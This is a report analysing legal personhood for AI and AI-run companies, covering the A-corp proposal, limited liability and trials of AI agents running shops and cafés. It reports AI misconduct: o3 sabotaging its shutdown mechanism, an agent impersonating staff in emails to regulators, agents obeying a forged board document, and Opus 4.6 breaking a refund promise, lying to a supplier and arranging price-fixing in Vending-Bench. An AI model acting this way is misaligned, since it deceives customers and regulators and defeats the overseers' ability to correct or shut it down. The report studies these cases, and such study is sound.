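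In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues much more definitely that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Companies are groups of people, and their decisions can ultimately be traced to managers and shareholders, whereas an AI system is something people made, and even its makers may not understand why it acted as it did. Like Bryson and colleagues, he fears that the people who built or deployed a system would use its legal personhood to avoid responsibility.

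If a company dumps chemicals in a river, investigators can find the lorry driver, ask who gave the order and learn whether the directors knew. If an AI agent hired the lorry, they may have only the agent's records. Company law often tries to keep a person among the decision-makers, and most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that a program called Vital had joined its board, but it later conceded that it merely treated the program as a board member with observer status.

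Chesterman's claim about tracing decisions is a little too strong. In the factory example, the decision leads back to three directors, two of whom opposed it. Investigators could still question all three, however, and a court could hold them to their duties. He also recognises that some legal persons are not groups of people, including temples in India and a river in New Zealand. These examples show that a legal person can exist without human members. They do little to weaken his argument, because human representatives act for the temples and the river, so the examples don't show that a legal person can safely act without human beings.

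One reply relies on a hybrid model of the company, in which the grant, association and real-entity theories are each partly right. An AI system could fit the same model. A legislature would decide which rights it had. Its designers, manufacturers and users would correspond to the people in a company, and the law could still hold them responsible. The AI would be more of an actor in its own right than a company is, because it can carry out its decisions without an employee.

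As the hybrid model shows, AI systems have people behind them, so a legislature could give a system rights without releasing those people from liability. But an engineer who worked on an AI system two years ago is not much like a shareholder or a director. Shareholders can vote to replace a manager today, whereas the engineer may have left the firm and has no idea what the system is doing. The hybrid model also undermines its own conclusion, because the independence that makes an AI system a plausible legal person also makes it riskier to grant it that status.

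Chesterman's objection therefore applies most strongly to AI personhood and to companies that no one owns, and much less to an AI manager that human owners can dismiss. He accepts that legislatures could create corporate structures for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability is transparent and subject to the usual rules. He sees no need for new legal persons in ordinary business, since the law already treats a program's trades as its user's.

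### What counts as one AI

Suppose a lender's AI agent lies to a customer about an interest rate, and a court wants to penalise the AI itself. At least three things could count as "the AI":

- **The model's weights** are the numbers that training produces. One set of weights may serve millions of users.
- **A running copy** is the model at work on a particular task. It may exist for only a few minutes.
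- **An agent with memory** combines a model with stored notes, instructions and access to accounts. It can last for years, even if the lender changes the model underneath.

Withdrawing the weights would take the model away from millions of people who had nothing to do with the loan. The running copy that lied has probably finished its work and stopped running. Deleting the agent and its memory seems more targeted, but the lender could keep a backup and restart it under another name.

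Companies have a milder version of this problem. Kuipers notes that, unlike humans, they can split, merge and own one another, and that people create dummy companies to hide who is responsible. The law handles this mostly through registration. A company remains the same company even if its whole staff leaves, because its entry in the register continues, and when two companies merge, the law determines which one takes on the debts. AI systems have no comparable register, and copying one costs almost nothing.

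*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which a householder accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to probe nearby networks. A home assistant helps to coordinate them, and an outside service supplies maps. Three months later the FBI visits because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The records point to a copy that nobody admits to running, and the small agents no longer exist.

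Counting by model would separate agents that worked together, and would treat the household's copies and a stranger's as the same AI. Counting by running copy would produce dozens of suspects, most of which would no longer be running. Arbel and colleagues would count by goals, as Salib and Goldstein had suggested for copies that can coordinate. They explain why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does will never change Betty's behaviour, so a court should treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on, so a court should treat them as one.

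Nobody can reliably read an AI system's goals from its weights, and behaviour can mislead because two copies may act alike for different reasons. Goals can also refer to the agent that has them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, a copy that wants to be the one that helps a user may compete with other copies that want the same thing.

Arbel and colleagues infer from an experiment by Palisade Research that at least some AI models extend self-interested concern to their copies. In the experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed. But the models may simply have responded to the wording, and behaviour that changes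 this much with a few words would be a poor basis for a legal definition.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the question with an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, an AI-run company with identifiable human owners, as in Delaware's draft. Their main additions are a technical system for proving which acts belong to the company and, eventually, a law requiring AI agents to use an A-corp whenever they take significant actions in public.

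The first purpose is to establish "thin identity", which means knowing which people are behind an agent. Owners would have to identify themselves, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the register recorded it. The supplier with the unpaid packaging bill could then identify the company, and investigators could find its owners. Banks must already identify their customers for similar reasons. Without such a rule, even an honest user might prefer agents that nobody can trace, since any agent could make an expensive mistake.

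Thick identity means being able to tell AI agents apart, so that a penalty affects the one that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues think holding humans liable is not enough because people cannot watch everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee murdered people, it would be perverse for the law to hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped. They believe the same is true of AI agents that make decisions nobody reviews.

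#### How the keys work

When someone forms an A-corp, an AI manager receives a secret digital key that lets whoever holds it spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue digital tokens that grant narrower permissions. In the internet example, one copy might receive a token to inspect the network settings without changing them, another to look for outside services without paying for them, and a third to spend up to $100.

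A public register would hold matching information that lets outsiders check a key or token without learning the secret. Web browsers already confirm a website's identity similarly. Before accepting an order for $12,000, a supplier's software could check whether the agent has authority to spend that much, and reject the order if the agent's limit is $10,000. With a human buyer, the supplier might have to ask what the board had approved, or rely on legal rules about how much authority the buyer appeared to have.

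Under the proposal, anything done with a valid key or token counts as the A-corp's act, and the company cannot argue that one of its agents exceeded its instructions. This is simpler for outsiders, but the company's protection then depends entirely on keeping the key safe. A thief who copied the master key could sell everything the company owned, and on a strict reading the sale would be valid. A legislature would probably want an exception for theft, which would bring back some of the factual disputes the keys were meant to avoid.

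#### How scarce resources sort agents

The claim that A-corps would produce thick identity depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An AI agent needs computing power to run, and usually money or other property, whatever its goals. If it gets these through an A-corp, it has a reason to protect the company's assets. It will therefore give wide powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow ones to agents it doesn't trust. Over time, each A-corp should come to behave like a single agent with fairly consistent aims, without any official having to work out what those aims are.

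AI managers will sometimes misjudge one another. If two agents with incompatible goals both control an A-corp's money, each has a reason to spend it before the other does, and the money soon runs out. Arbel and colleagues, who describe A-corps as "markets for personal identity", expect such companies to disappear and better-organised ones to survive, as happens with human firms.

This selection could work, but it would not necessarily favour good behaviour. A failed A-corp may leave suppliers unpaid. An A-corp that commits fraud without being caught will have more money than an honest competitor, and it may be just as coherent. Selection favours obeying the law only as far as courts and police can detect violations.

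Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that owners create another difficulty. An owner can take the company's money as dividends and close the company, so an AI manager whose private goals differ from the owner's has less reason to build up assets that it may never be able to use. They suggest that an owner might let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary, but their proposal does not require this. An AI whose only goal is to run the business well would not need a salary, though it would also raise fewer legal concerns.

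The counting problem could also arise with A-corps themselves. An AI agent that controlled two A-corps could commit an offence through the poorer one and keep its savings in the other. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage agents from multiplying companies, but those costs have not stopped people from setting up shell companies. A register of human owners would help more, because it could show that the same person owned both A-corps.

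Like the European Parliament's proposed register of robots, the system would not cover agents that never register. Arbel and colleagues concede that voluntary use would not be enough, partly because a buyer of illegal goods would prefer not to check. They would require businesses to verify the AI agents they deal with, and suggest that businesses that didn't might share liability for any harm the agent caused. They compare stolen weights that nobody will run to DNA in a test tube. The rule would make it harder for an escaped agent to buy computing power, at least from sellers who obeyed it.

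### Two copies with one account

Arbel and colleagues give the example of two copies of one model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Suppose both work through the same A-corp, which has $1,000, and each flight costs $600.

If the Istanbul copy holds the master key, it might give the Copenhagen copy a token to spend $50 on a taxi to the airport. If the Copenhagen copy then tries to buy its own flight, the airline's check fails, without anyone having to decide whether the two copies are one AI or two.

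If both copies hold the master key, the Copenhagen copy can buy its ticket first. The purchase binds the A-corp, and the Istanbul copy has no legal complaint because it has no legal status apart from the company. If both buy on credit at the same moment, the A-corp owes $1,200 but can pay only $1,000. The airlines still know whom to claim against, so it is clear who is liable under a contract even when the A-corp's internal organisation is poor.

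Penalties are harder to make effective. The Copenhagen copy might use stolen discount codes to get a cheaper fare, then finish its task and disappear. If a month later a court orders the A-corp to pay $300, that copy loses nothing. The human owner and any AI manager that still needs the money bear the loss, so the penalty works only if one of them can supervise the next copy more carefully. Companies respond in much the same way when a dishonest temporary worker vanishes. But if the A-corp has no further business and its AI managers have no more use for its money, only the owner has a reason to care about the penalty.

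The A-corp would be the wrong unit to act against if the fault were in the model's weights. Suppose every copy of a model uses stolen codes whenever it finds them, and thousands of A-corps run that model. Dissolving one company would leave the fault in all the others, so the useful remedy would be to make the developer repair or withdraw the model. The proposed register would record owners, keys and permissions, but to find the other companies at risk, officials would also need a record of which models each one runs.

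## Whether limited liability would make AI-run companies more harmful

An A-corp with $1,000 can pay a $300 fine, but if its agents do $1 million of damage, a court can take only the $1,000, and the owners normally pay nothing more. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company may take on too much risky business and spend too little on safety. A company that owns $30,000, for example, has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one.

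### An invented drone company

Suppose an AI-run company delivers parcels by drone. (The figures here are invented.) Each year there is a 5 per cent chance of an accident that costs strangers $1 million. Better maintenance would cost $20,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $50,000 to $10,000 a year, so $20,000 of maintenance would save society $40,000.

If the company has assets of $100,000, that is the most it can lose. Maintenance costs $20,000 but reduces the company's expected loss by only $4,000, from $5,000 to $1,000. A manager interested only in the company's money would skip the maintenance.

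| Who bears the cost | Expected yearly cost without maintenance | Expected yearly cost with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| A company with $100,000 | $5,000 | $21,000 |
| A company with $500,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| A company with $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |

Maintenance lowers the probability by four percentage points, so it saves the company 4 per cent of whatever it has at stake. That saving reaches $20,000 when the stake is $500,000. In general, the stake has to be at least the cost of care divided by the reduction in probability. (If the company pays for maintenance out of the same assets, the threshold is slightly lower, at $495,000, because an accident would have taken some of that money anyway.)

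The threshold also depends on the liability rule. The table assumes strict liability, which opponents of AI personhood often recommend. Under a negligence rule, a company that maintained its drones properly would owe nothing after an accident, so maintenance would save it the full 5 per cent of its stake and be worth buying once that stake reached $400,000. Shavell concludes that this makes the judgment-proof problem less pronounced under negligence. But a negligence rule leaves the victims of a careful company without compensation and requires a court to decide how carefully an AI agent should have behaved.

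Besides neglecting maintenance, a company with too little at stake may run the service even when the harm to others and any maintenance cost more than the profit. The company with $100,000 would run it for any yearly profit above $5,000, even though its careless flying costs other people $50,000 on average. With just over $500,000 in assets, it would maintain the drones, but it would still fly them for a profit of $27,000, when the harm and the maintenance together cost $30,000. It would need $1 million at stake to make both decisions correctly.

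### Requiring capital or insurance

A legislature could require the drone company to hold $500,000 before it flies. Delaware's draft lets an official set the minimum capital. The example suggests that a single minimum for every business would work badly, because the right amount depends on how much precautions cost and how much risk they remove.

A capital requirement can also keep out companies that ought to operate. If a company with $100,000 ran a service worth $60,000 a year, society would gain even if the company never maintained its drones, but the requirement would ban it. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) uses a formal model and finds that, for this reason, the best capital requirement is always below the full harm. He adds that the problem is smaller where firms can raise more money. If a company held only a required $500,000, the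 victims of a $1 million accident would still get just half of what they were owed.

Insurance can cover the whole loss without requiring the company to own $1 million. Ignoring the insurer's overheads, full cover would cost $50,000 a year for a careless company and $10,000 for a careful one. If the insurer can check the maintenance, the company can spend $20,000 on it to save $40,000 in premiums, which even a company with $100,000 can afford. But such a company would not buy the policy voluntarily, because maintenance and the premium together cost $30,000 and going without both costs it only $5,000, so the law would have to make insurance compulsory.

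If the insurer cannot check whether the company maintains its drones, the premium is the same either way. Full cover then removes the small incentive the company had to maintain them, since it no longer loses its $100,000 after an accident. Shavell finds that in such cases a capital requirement can work better than compulsory insurance. He also thinks neither is usually desirable when only a firm's own customers are at risk, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for the product. The case for both is strongest when the risk falls on strangers, such as the people under the drones.

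### What happened when parent companies got more protection

Much of the evidence on ordinary companies concerns subsidiaries, whose parent companies also have limited liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about who pays to clean up toxic sites when the subsidiary that polluted them is insolvent. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court rejected both tests and held that a parent pays only if it operated the polluting facility itself or if a court pierces the corporate veil.

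Companies in other parts of the country already had roughly this protection, which made a comparison possible. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses federal data on toxic chemicals from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. It compares plants in regions where the ruling strengthened the parent's protection with plants in regions where the ruling changed little. It also compares plants owned by the same parent, so a general change in a parent's policy could not explain any difference between them.

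Over the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the affected plants relative to the others. Output and employment did not measurably change, but the plants became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to modify equipment or processes to reduce pollution, a choice similar to the drone company's choice about maintenance. The rise in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less solvent. Pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, as one would expect if the ruling was the cause.

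The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Nearly 85 per cent of the observations show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. Their percentages are the change divided by the average of the logged figures, not by total pounds of waste. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) cites the study as a prominent use of this method, and reports earlier research showing that such estimates change with the unit of measurement and should not be read as percentages. It also warns that Poisson regression, the usual replacement, is often not the best choice. This criticism applies less to the finding about equipment, which is based on whether a plant took a step, not on how many pounds it released.

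The plants also reported their own emissions, although the government audits the reports and can punish false ones. The ruling changed the protection for parent companies, not for individual shareholders, while other environmental laws still applied. The study is therefore good evidence that companies respond to a modest change in who pays, but it can't show how much pollution limited liability causes in total.

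Later work suggests that companies also structure themselves to take advantage of limited liability. Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal examined 7,400 US businesses belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. The most polluting sites were mostly several layers below the parent, and the pattern was stronger where the parent's home state had strict environmental standards. These findings are correlational, and a group might have bought its dirtiest plants as separate companies for other reasons. An AI agent that could form subsidiaries cheaply could use the same structure with more layers.

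### Texas drillers and compulsory cover

A 2001 Texas law applied one of the remedies by requiring oil and gas firms to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, so safer drillers could pay less. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that environmental outcomes among small firms improved substantially and their production fell. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and stayed about the same among large ones. The small firms with the worst records left the market, and most of the lost production moved to larger, cleaner firms.

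This closely matches the drone example. The law affected the firms that had too little to lose, changing both how carefully they worked and whether they worked at all.

Such cover helps only if there is enough of it. Texas collects bonds from oil companies before they start operating, based on how many wells they have, but a campaigner quoted in the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* expected taxpayers to pay for plugging wells that bankrupt firms had abandoned. A company can also move its assets before anyone claims them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that the oil firm Remnant filed for bankruptcy within four years of arriving in New Mexico, leaving 401 wells, and that its leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. Checking a company's capital only at registration would do little to prevent this.

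### When the owner stays out of the way

Courts seldom pierce the corporate veil to reach an owner whose only fault is underfunding the company. Akey and Appel cite research finding that undercapitalisation "rarely, if ever" justifies piercing on its own. In *Adams v. Cape* (1990), the subject of *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2015), American asbestos victims tried to make the British parent company Cape Industries pay. The English Court of Appeal refused, and held that a group may use its corporate structure to keep future liabilities away from the parent.

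Direct liability under the *Bestfoods* test is more promising in some cases. A federal court in Michigan applied the test to air pollution from a coke plant and held a parent and two affiliates liable as the plant's operators. Sidley (2026) reports a civil penalty of $100 million and another $20 million for the affected community. The subsidiary, EES Coke, had no employees, and its parent companies' employees ran the plant. ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From Michigan Decision* advises companies to treat subsidiaries without employees as a warning sign.

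The test could work quite differently for an AI-run company, which may also have no employees. If the parent's engineers approve the AI agent's decisions, a court could find that the parent operates the business. If the parent appoints the agent and leaves it alone, the parent looks more like an ordinary shareholder. An owner who supervises the agent would then be more likely to be held liable than one who ignores it. A legislature could avoid this by making owners liable for harm up to a fixed amount, whether or not they supervised the agent.

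### Finding the owner

Owners cannot be held liable if nobody can find them. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily people can buy anonymous companies. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards require these firms to verify a customer's identity. Of the replies, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, while offering extra money for secrecy made them less likely to ask for documents.

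The researchers stopped before buying anything, so some providers might have asked for documents later. But they contacted the providers entirely by email, which an AI agent could easily do, and a provider that does not check passports would not notice that a customer lacks one.

When LoPucki warned about algorithmic entities, a bill to identify the people who control American companies was still pending in Congress. Its successor, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least a quarter of them or had substantial control. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. A founder who used Bayern's method to form an LLC in Delaware would therefore have nothing to report under the federal law. With this exemption, LoPucki's concern about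 disclosure is nearly as strong as when he raised it.

The European Union has kept its ownership registers but narrowed access to them. In November 2022 its Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, a rule that had opened them to the general public. A 2024 directive lets people with a legitimate interest consult them, including journalists and campaigners against financial crime. If a company cannot identify an owner, EU rules require it to name its senior managers instead. That works for an ordinary company with scattered shareholders, but an ownerless company run by an AI might have no human to name as an owner or a senior manager.

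### Limited liability without an investor

Milei credits limited liability with unleashing "capitalism's full potential", Mint reports, and he wants companies that need no human shareholders. The usual argument for limited liability depends on human shareholders. A woman who puts $1,000 into each of fifty companies cannot watch them all. If she could lose her house over the debts of any one of them, she would buy shares in very few, and she would want to know how rich the other shareholders were, since they would share those debts. Limited liability lets her spread her savings and lets companies raise small sums from thousands of strangers.

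This is a serious benefit, although the history of California and American Express suggests that large companies could raise money without limited liability. The benefit applies equally to an AI-run company that sells shares to the public, because replacing the chief executive with software makes it no easier for a small investor to check what the company does, and may make it harder.

Limited liability has much less benefit where a single company owns the AI-run company, as in Delaware's proposed trial. Akey and Appel note that many of its advantages, such as lower monitoring costs, do not extend to parents and their subsidiaries. A parent with one subsidiary can monitor it, and the parent's own shareholders already have limited liability, so they would not lose more than they invested if the parent had to pay. Making the parent pay might discourage some useful experiments, but a cap on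 its liability would deal with that better than a complete exemption.

Limited liability protects a company's owners, so abolishing it would change nothing for a company without owners, which could still lose only what it has. Banks might lend to such a company, but a lender risks only its loan and may demand security over the company's assets. Aron Salomon's secured loan ranked ahead of his company's ordinary creditors, and a bank's could rank ahead of people injured by a drone. If the company held $500,000, all of it borrowed on these terms, it might have nothing left for the injured people. Its required capital would therefore have to exceed its debts, and the law would have to stop secured lenders from taking that capital before the injured are paid.

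### Matching the safeguards to the failures

| Safeguard | What it can put right | Where it fails for an AI-run company |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | Too little spending on care | The company may pay the money out before a claim, or cause far more harm than it covers |
| Compulsory insurance | Too little care, too much risky business and unpaid victims | Care may not improve if the insurer cannot check it |
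| Liability for the owner | Too little supervision and unpaid victims | There may be no owner, or the owner may be another company with few assets |
| Veil piercing | Deliberate abuse of the company | An honest but underfunded company usually falls outside it |
| Ownership register | Anonymous owners | It adds no money and has nobody to list for an ownerless company |
| Safety rules | Known dangers, before anyone is hurt | Regulators have to know what an AI agent should do |

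If a company has a solvent owner, making that owner liable is probably the simplest safeguard, because the owner can pay for harm and has a reason to supervise. If it has no owner, the main safeguards are capital, insurance and safety rules. Shavell also lists prison as a remedy for people with little to lose, but while a founder or supplier who broke the law could be imprisoned, the AI could not. Limited liability is therefore most dangerous for ownerless companies, where it is also least justified.

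Much then depends on whether insurers will sell the cover, and they have been cautious. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude liabilities from AI, including AI agents, from policies they offer. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. A broker at Aon told the newspaper that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one AI provider's mistake.

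In the drone example, an insurer that covers 1,000 careful companies for $1 million each expects about ten accidents a year, costing $10 million. If all the companies run the same model and an update makes every drone fail on the same day, the insurer owes $1 billion. It could have checked each company's maintenance and still missed the shared fault. To reduce this risk, the insurer could limit how many of its customers use the same model, or require the model's developer to carry part of the risk.

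Some insurers do sell cover for AI. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* described policies from the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses caused by faulty AI tools. A policy could pay out if a tool performed worse than the insurer had initially expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. The insurer therefore has to test the system first, and the results could allow it to charge careful companies less. Testing a chatbot that answers questions is easier than testing an agent that chooses its own projects.

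If insurers refuse to cover some kinds of agent, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban on companies that use them, including some whose expected harm is small. A government could respond by paying for losses above a set amount, as some do for nuclear accidents. But if it charged every company the same fee for that protection, the drone company would again save very little by maintaining its drones.

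## Whether AI agents can run businesses and respond to penalties

The drone company skips maintenance because its manager has calculated that prevention would cost more than the company stands to lose. Fines, capital requirements and insurance premiums depend on a manager who, like this one, notices costs and wants to avoid them. The case for AI-run companies also depends on the manager being good enough at business to keep the company solvent, and an AI agent might have either quality without the other.

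Most of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

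Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After an employee questioned this, Claudius said it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

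Claudius gave away stock even though it had been told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests. Its behavior is relevant to the argument between Harari and Milei, who both assumed that an AI would dread bankruptcy.

In a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). People still had to approve purchases, deliver the goods and get the agents out of bad deals.

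Anthropic also put a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive, partly to stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the business may have improved despite Cash, and that the compulsory price checks helped more. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so a company may gain little by adding an AI supervisor to an AI manager.

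The agents also made mistakes about the law and their own authority. They were ready to agree now on a price for onions to be bought months later, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire an employee to guard the fridge for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a vote on what to call the new chief executive, Claudius announced that a member of staff had won the job itself, and Anthropic had to step in and give it to Cash.

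Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested the system and talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). They also produced a document in which the company's board appeared to suspend Cash's powers, and the agents accepted it. Delaware's draft relies on an owner who can overrule or replace the AI manager, but that safeguard fails if the manager will obey anyone with a convincing document.

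By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines in offices for Andon Labs, with total sales of just over $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help. One agent held a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that the orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill. It asked Andon Labs for guidance only after someone questioned the finances, and then cancelled the orders.

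A real company could probably get out of the Cybertruck sale, because courts often refuse to enforce a bargain if the buyer knew the price was a mistake. Less absurd offers would be harder to undo. Under the A-corp proposal, anything an agent does with a valid key binds the company, so a customer who bought credit at half price in good faith would have a claim against the company's assets.

### A boutique and a café

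In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that sells books, candles and games. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on a Claude model, found painters, chose the stock and interviewed staff, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people signed the lease and helped with permits, and that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer.

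The shop has lost money throughout. Luna calculated early on that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg. Rent alone is about half of that, before wages, stock or the cost of running the model.

Accounts of the total loss differ. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. An SFGate reporter who visited in September wrote that $60,000 of the original money remained, which would make the loss $40,000. The two may count costs differently, since five months' rent alone is $37,500.

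Luna was lenient with its employees to the point of negligence. It approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel. One worker told the *New York Times* that they had to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation".

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the attendance policy it had written. A company that excuses lateness for months and then punishes it gives the worker grounds to argue that lateness was not the real reason, even if the dismissal sounds justified. The company would have to defend itself against that claim using Luna's records, even though Luna forgets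 its own rules.

It is also unclear how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when it gets stuck. The SFGate reporter thought people had to approve every decision. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he more or less ran the shop himself and the AI kept a checklist. An agent's description of its own independence is poor evidence, and the clerk had less reason to exaggerate Luna's.

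Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened the same month, run by an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. Mona arranged electricity and permits for outdoor seating, but also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee blamed this on the agent's limited memory, since it forgets an order once the record is no longer in the text the model can process at one time. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

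A newer model from OpenAI did not make the café profitable. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona responded to pastries going to waste in the summer by ending all fresh food orders, and that customers were walking out by November. This eliminated the cost of fresh food, but the café lost the sales that depended on it.

In a more serious incident during the café's first two weeks, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Argentina's draft would reserve certain acts for a human representative, but this safeguard fails if the agent can write in the representative's name and nobody checks.

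Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, is much more optimistic about simple businesses. He told *Fortune* in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than AI at running the vending machine in Anthropic's office, and that AI might be able to run something like Walmart in two years. He gave no financial accounts to support this, and his company has since begun offering its software to other businesses. *Fortune* had its own trial, described in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, an improvement on the agents that accepted the false board document. But it lost several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the deadline.

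Agents that have to invent a business seem to do worse. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think of a business and run it for real money. Eight of these businesses, including Same Day Funeral Programs and Santa Picked Up, had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142.

### Simulated businesses and worse behaviour

Simulations are cheaper than real shops and let researchers give several models the same test. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In one run the model decided to close the business and, when the daily charge continued, tried to report the charge to the FBI.

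An agent's worst runs matter more to a creditor than its average. The owners keep the profit from a very good year, while suppliers are never paid more than they are owed and may go unpaid after a very bad one. An agent with a high average and an occasional collapse is therefore a better prospect for the company's owners than for its creditors.

Newer models earn more in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of trading and includes dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make around $63,000.

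Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it earned some of its money dishonestly. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the model promised a simulated customer a refund and then chose not to send it. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In a version with competing agents, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices, which human managers have gone to prison for.

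Andon Labs found these cases by reading the model's messages and its written reasoning. The reasoning helps distinguish deliberately breaking a promise from forgetting it. In the refund case, the model had considered paying and decided to keep the money. But the post gives examples without rates, so an insurer could not use it to estimate how often such a manager would cheat. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, where nobody would lose real money.

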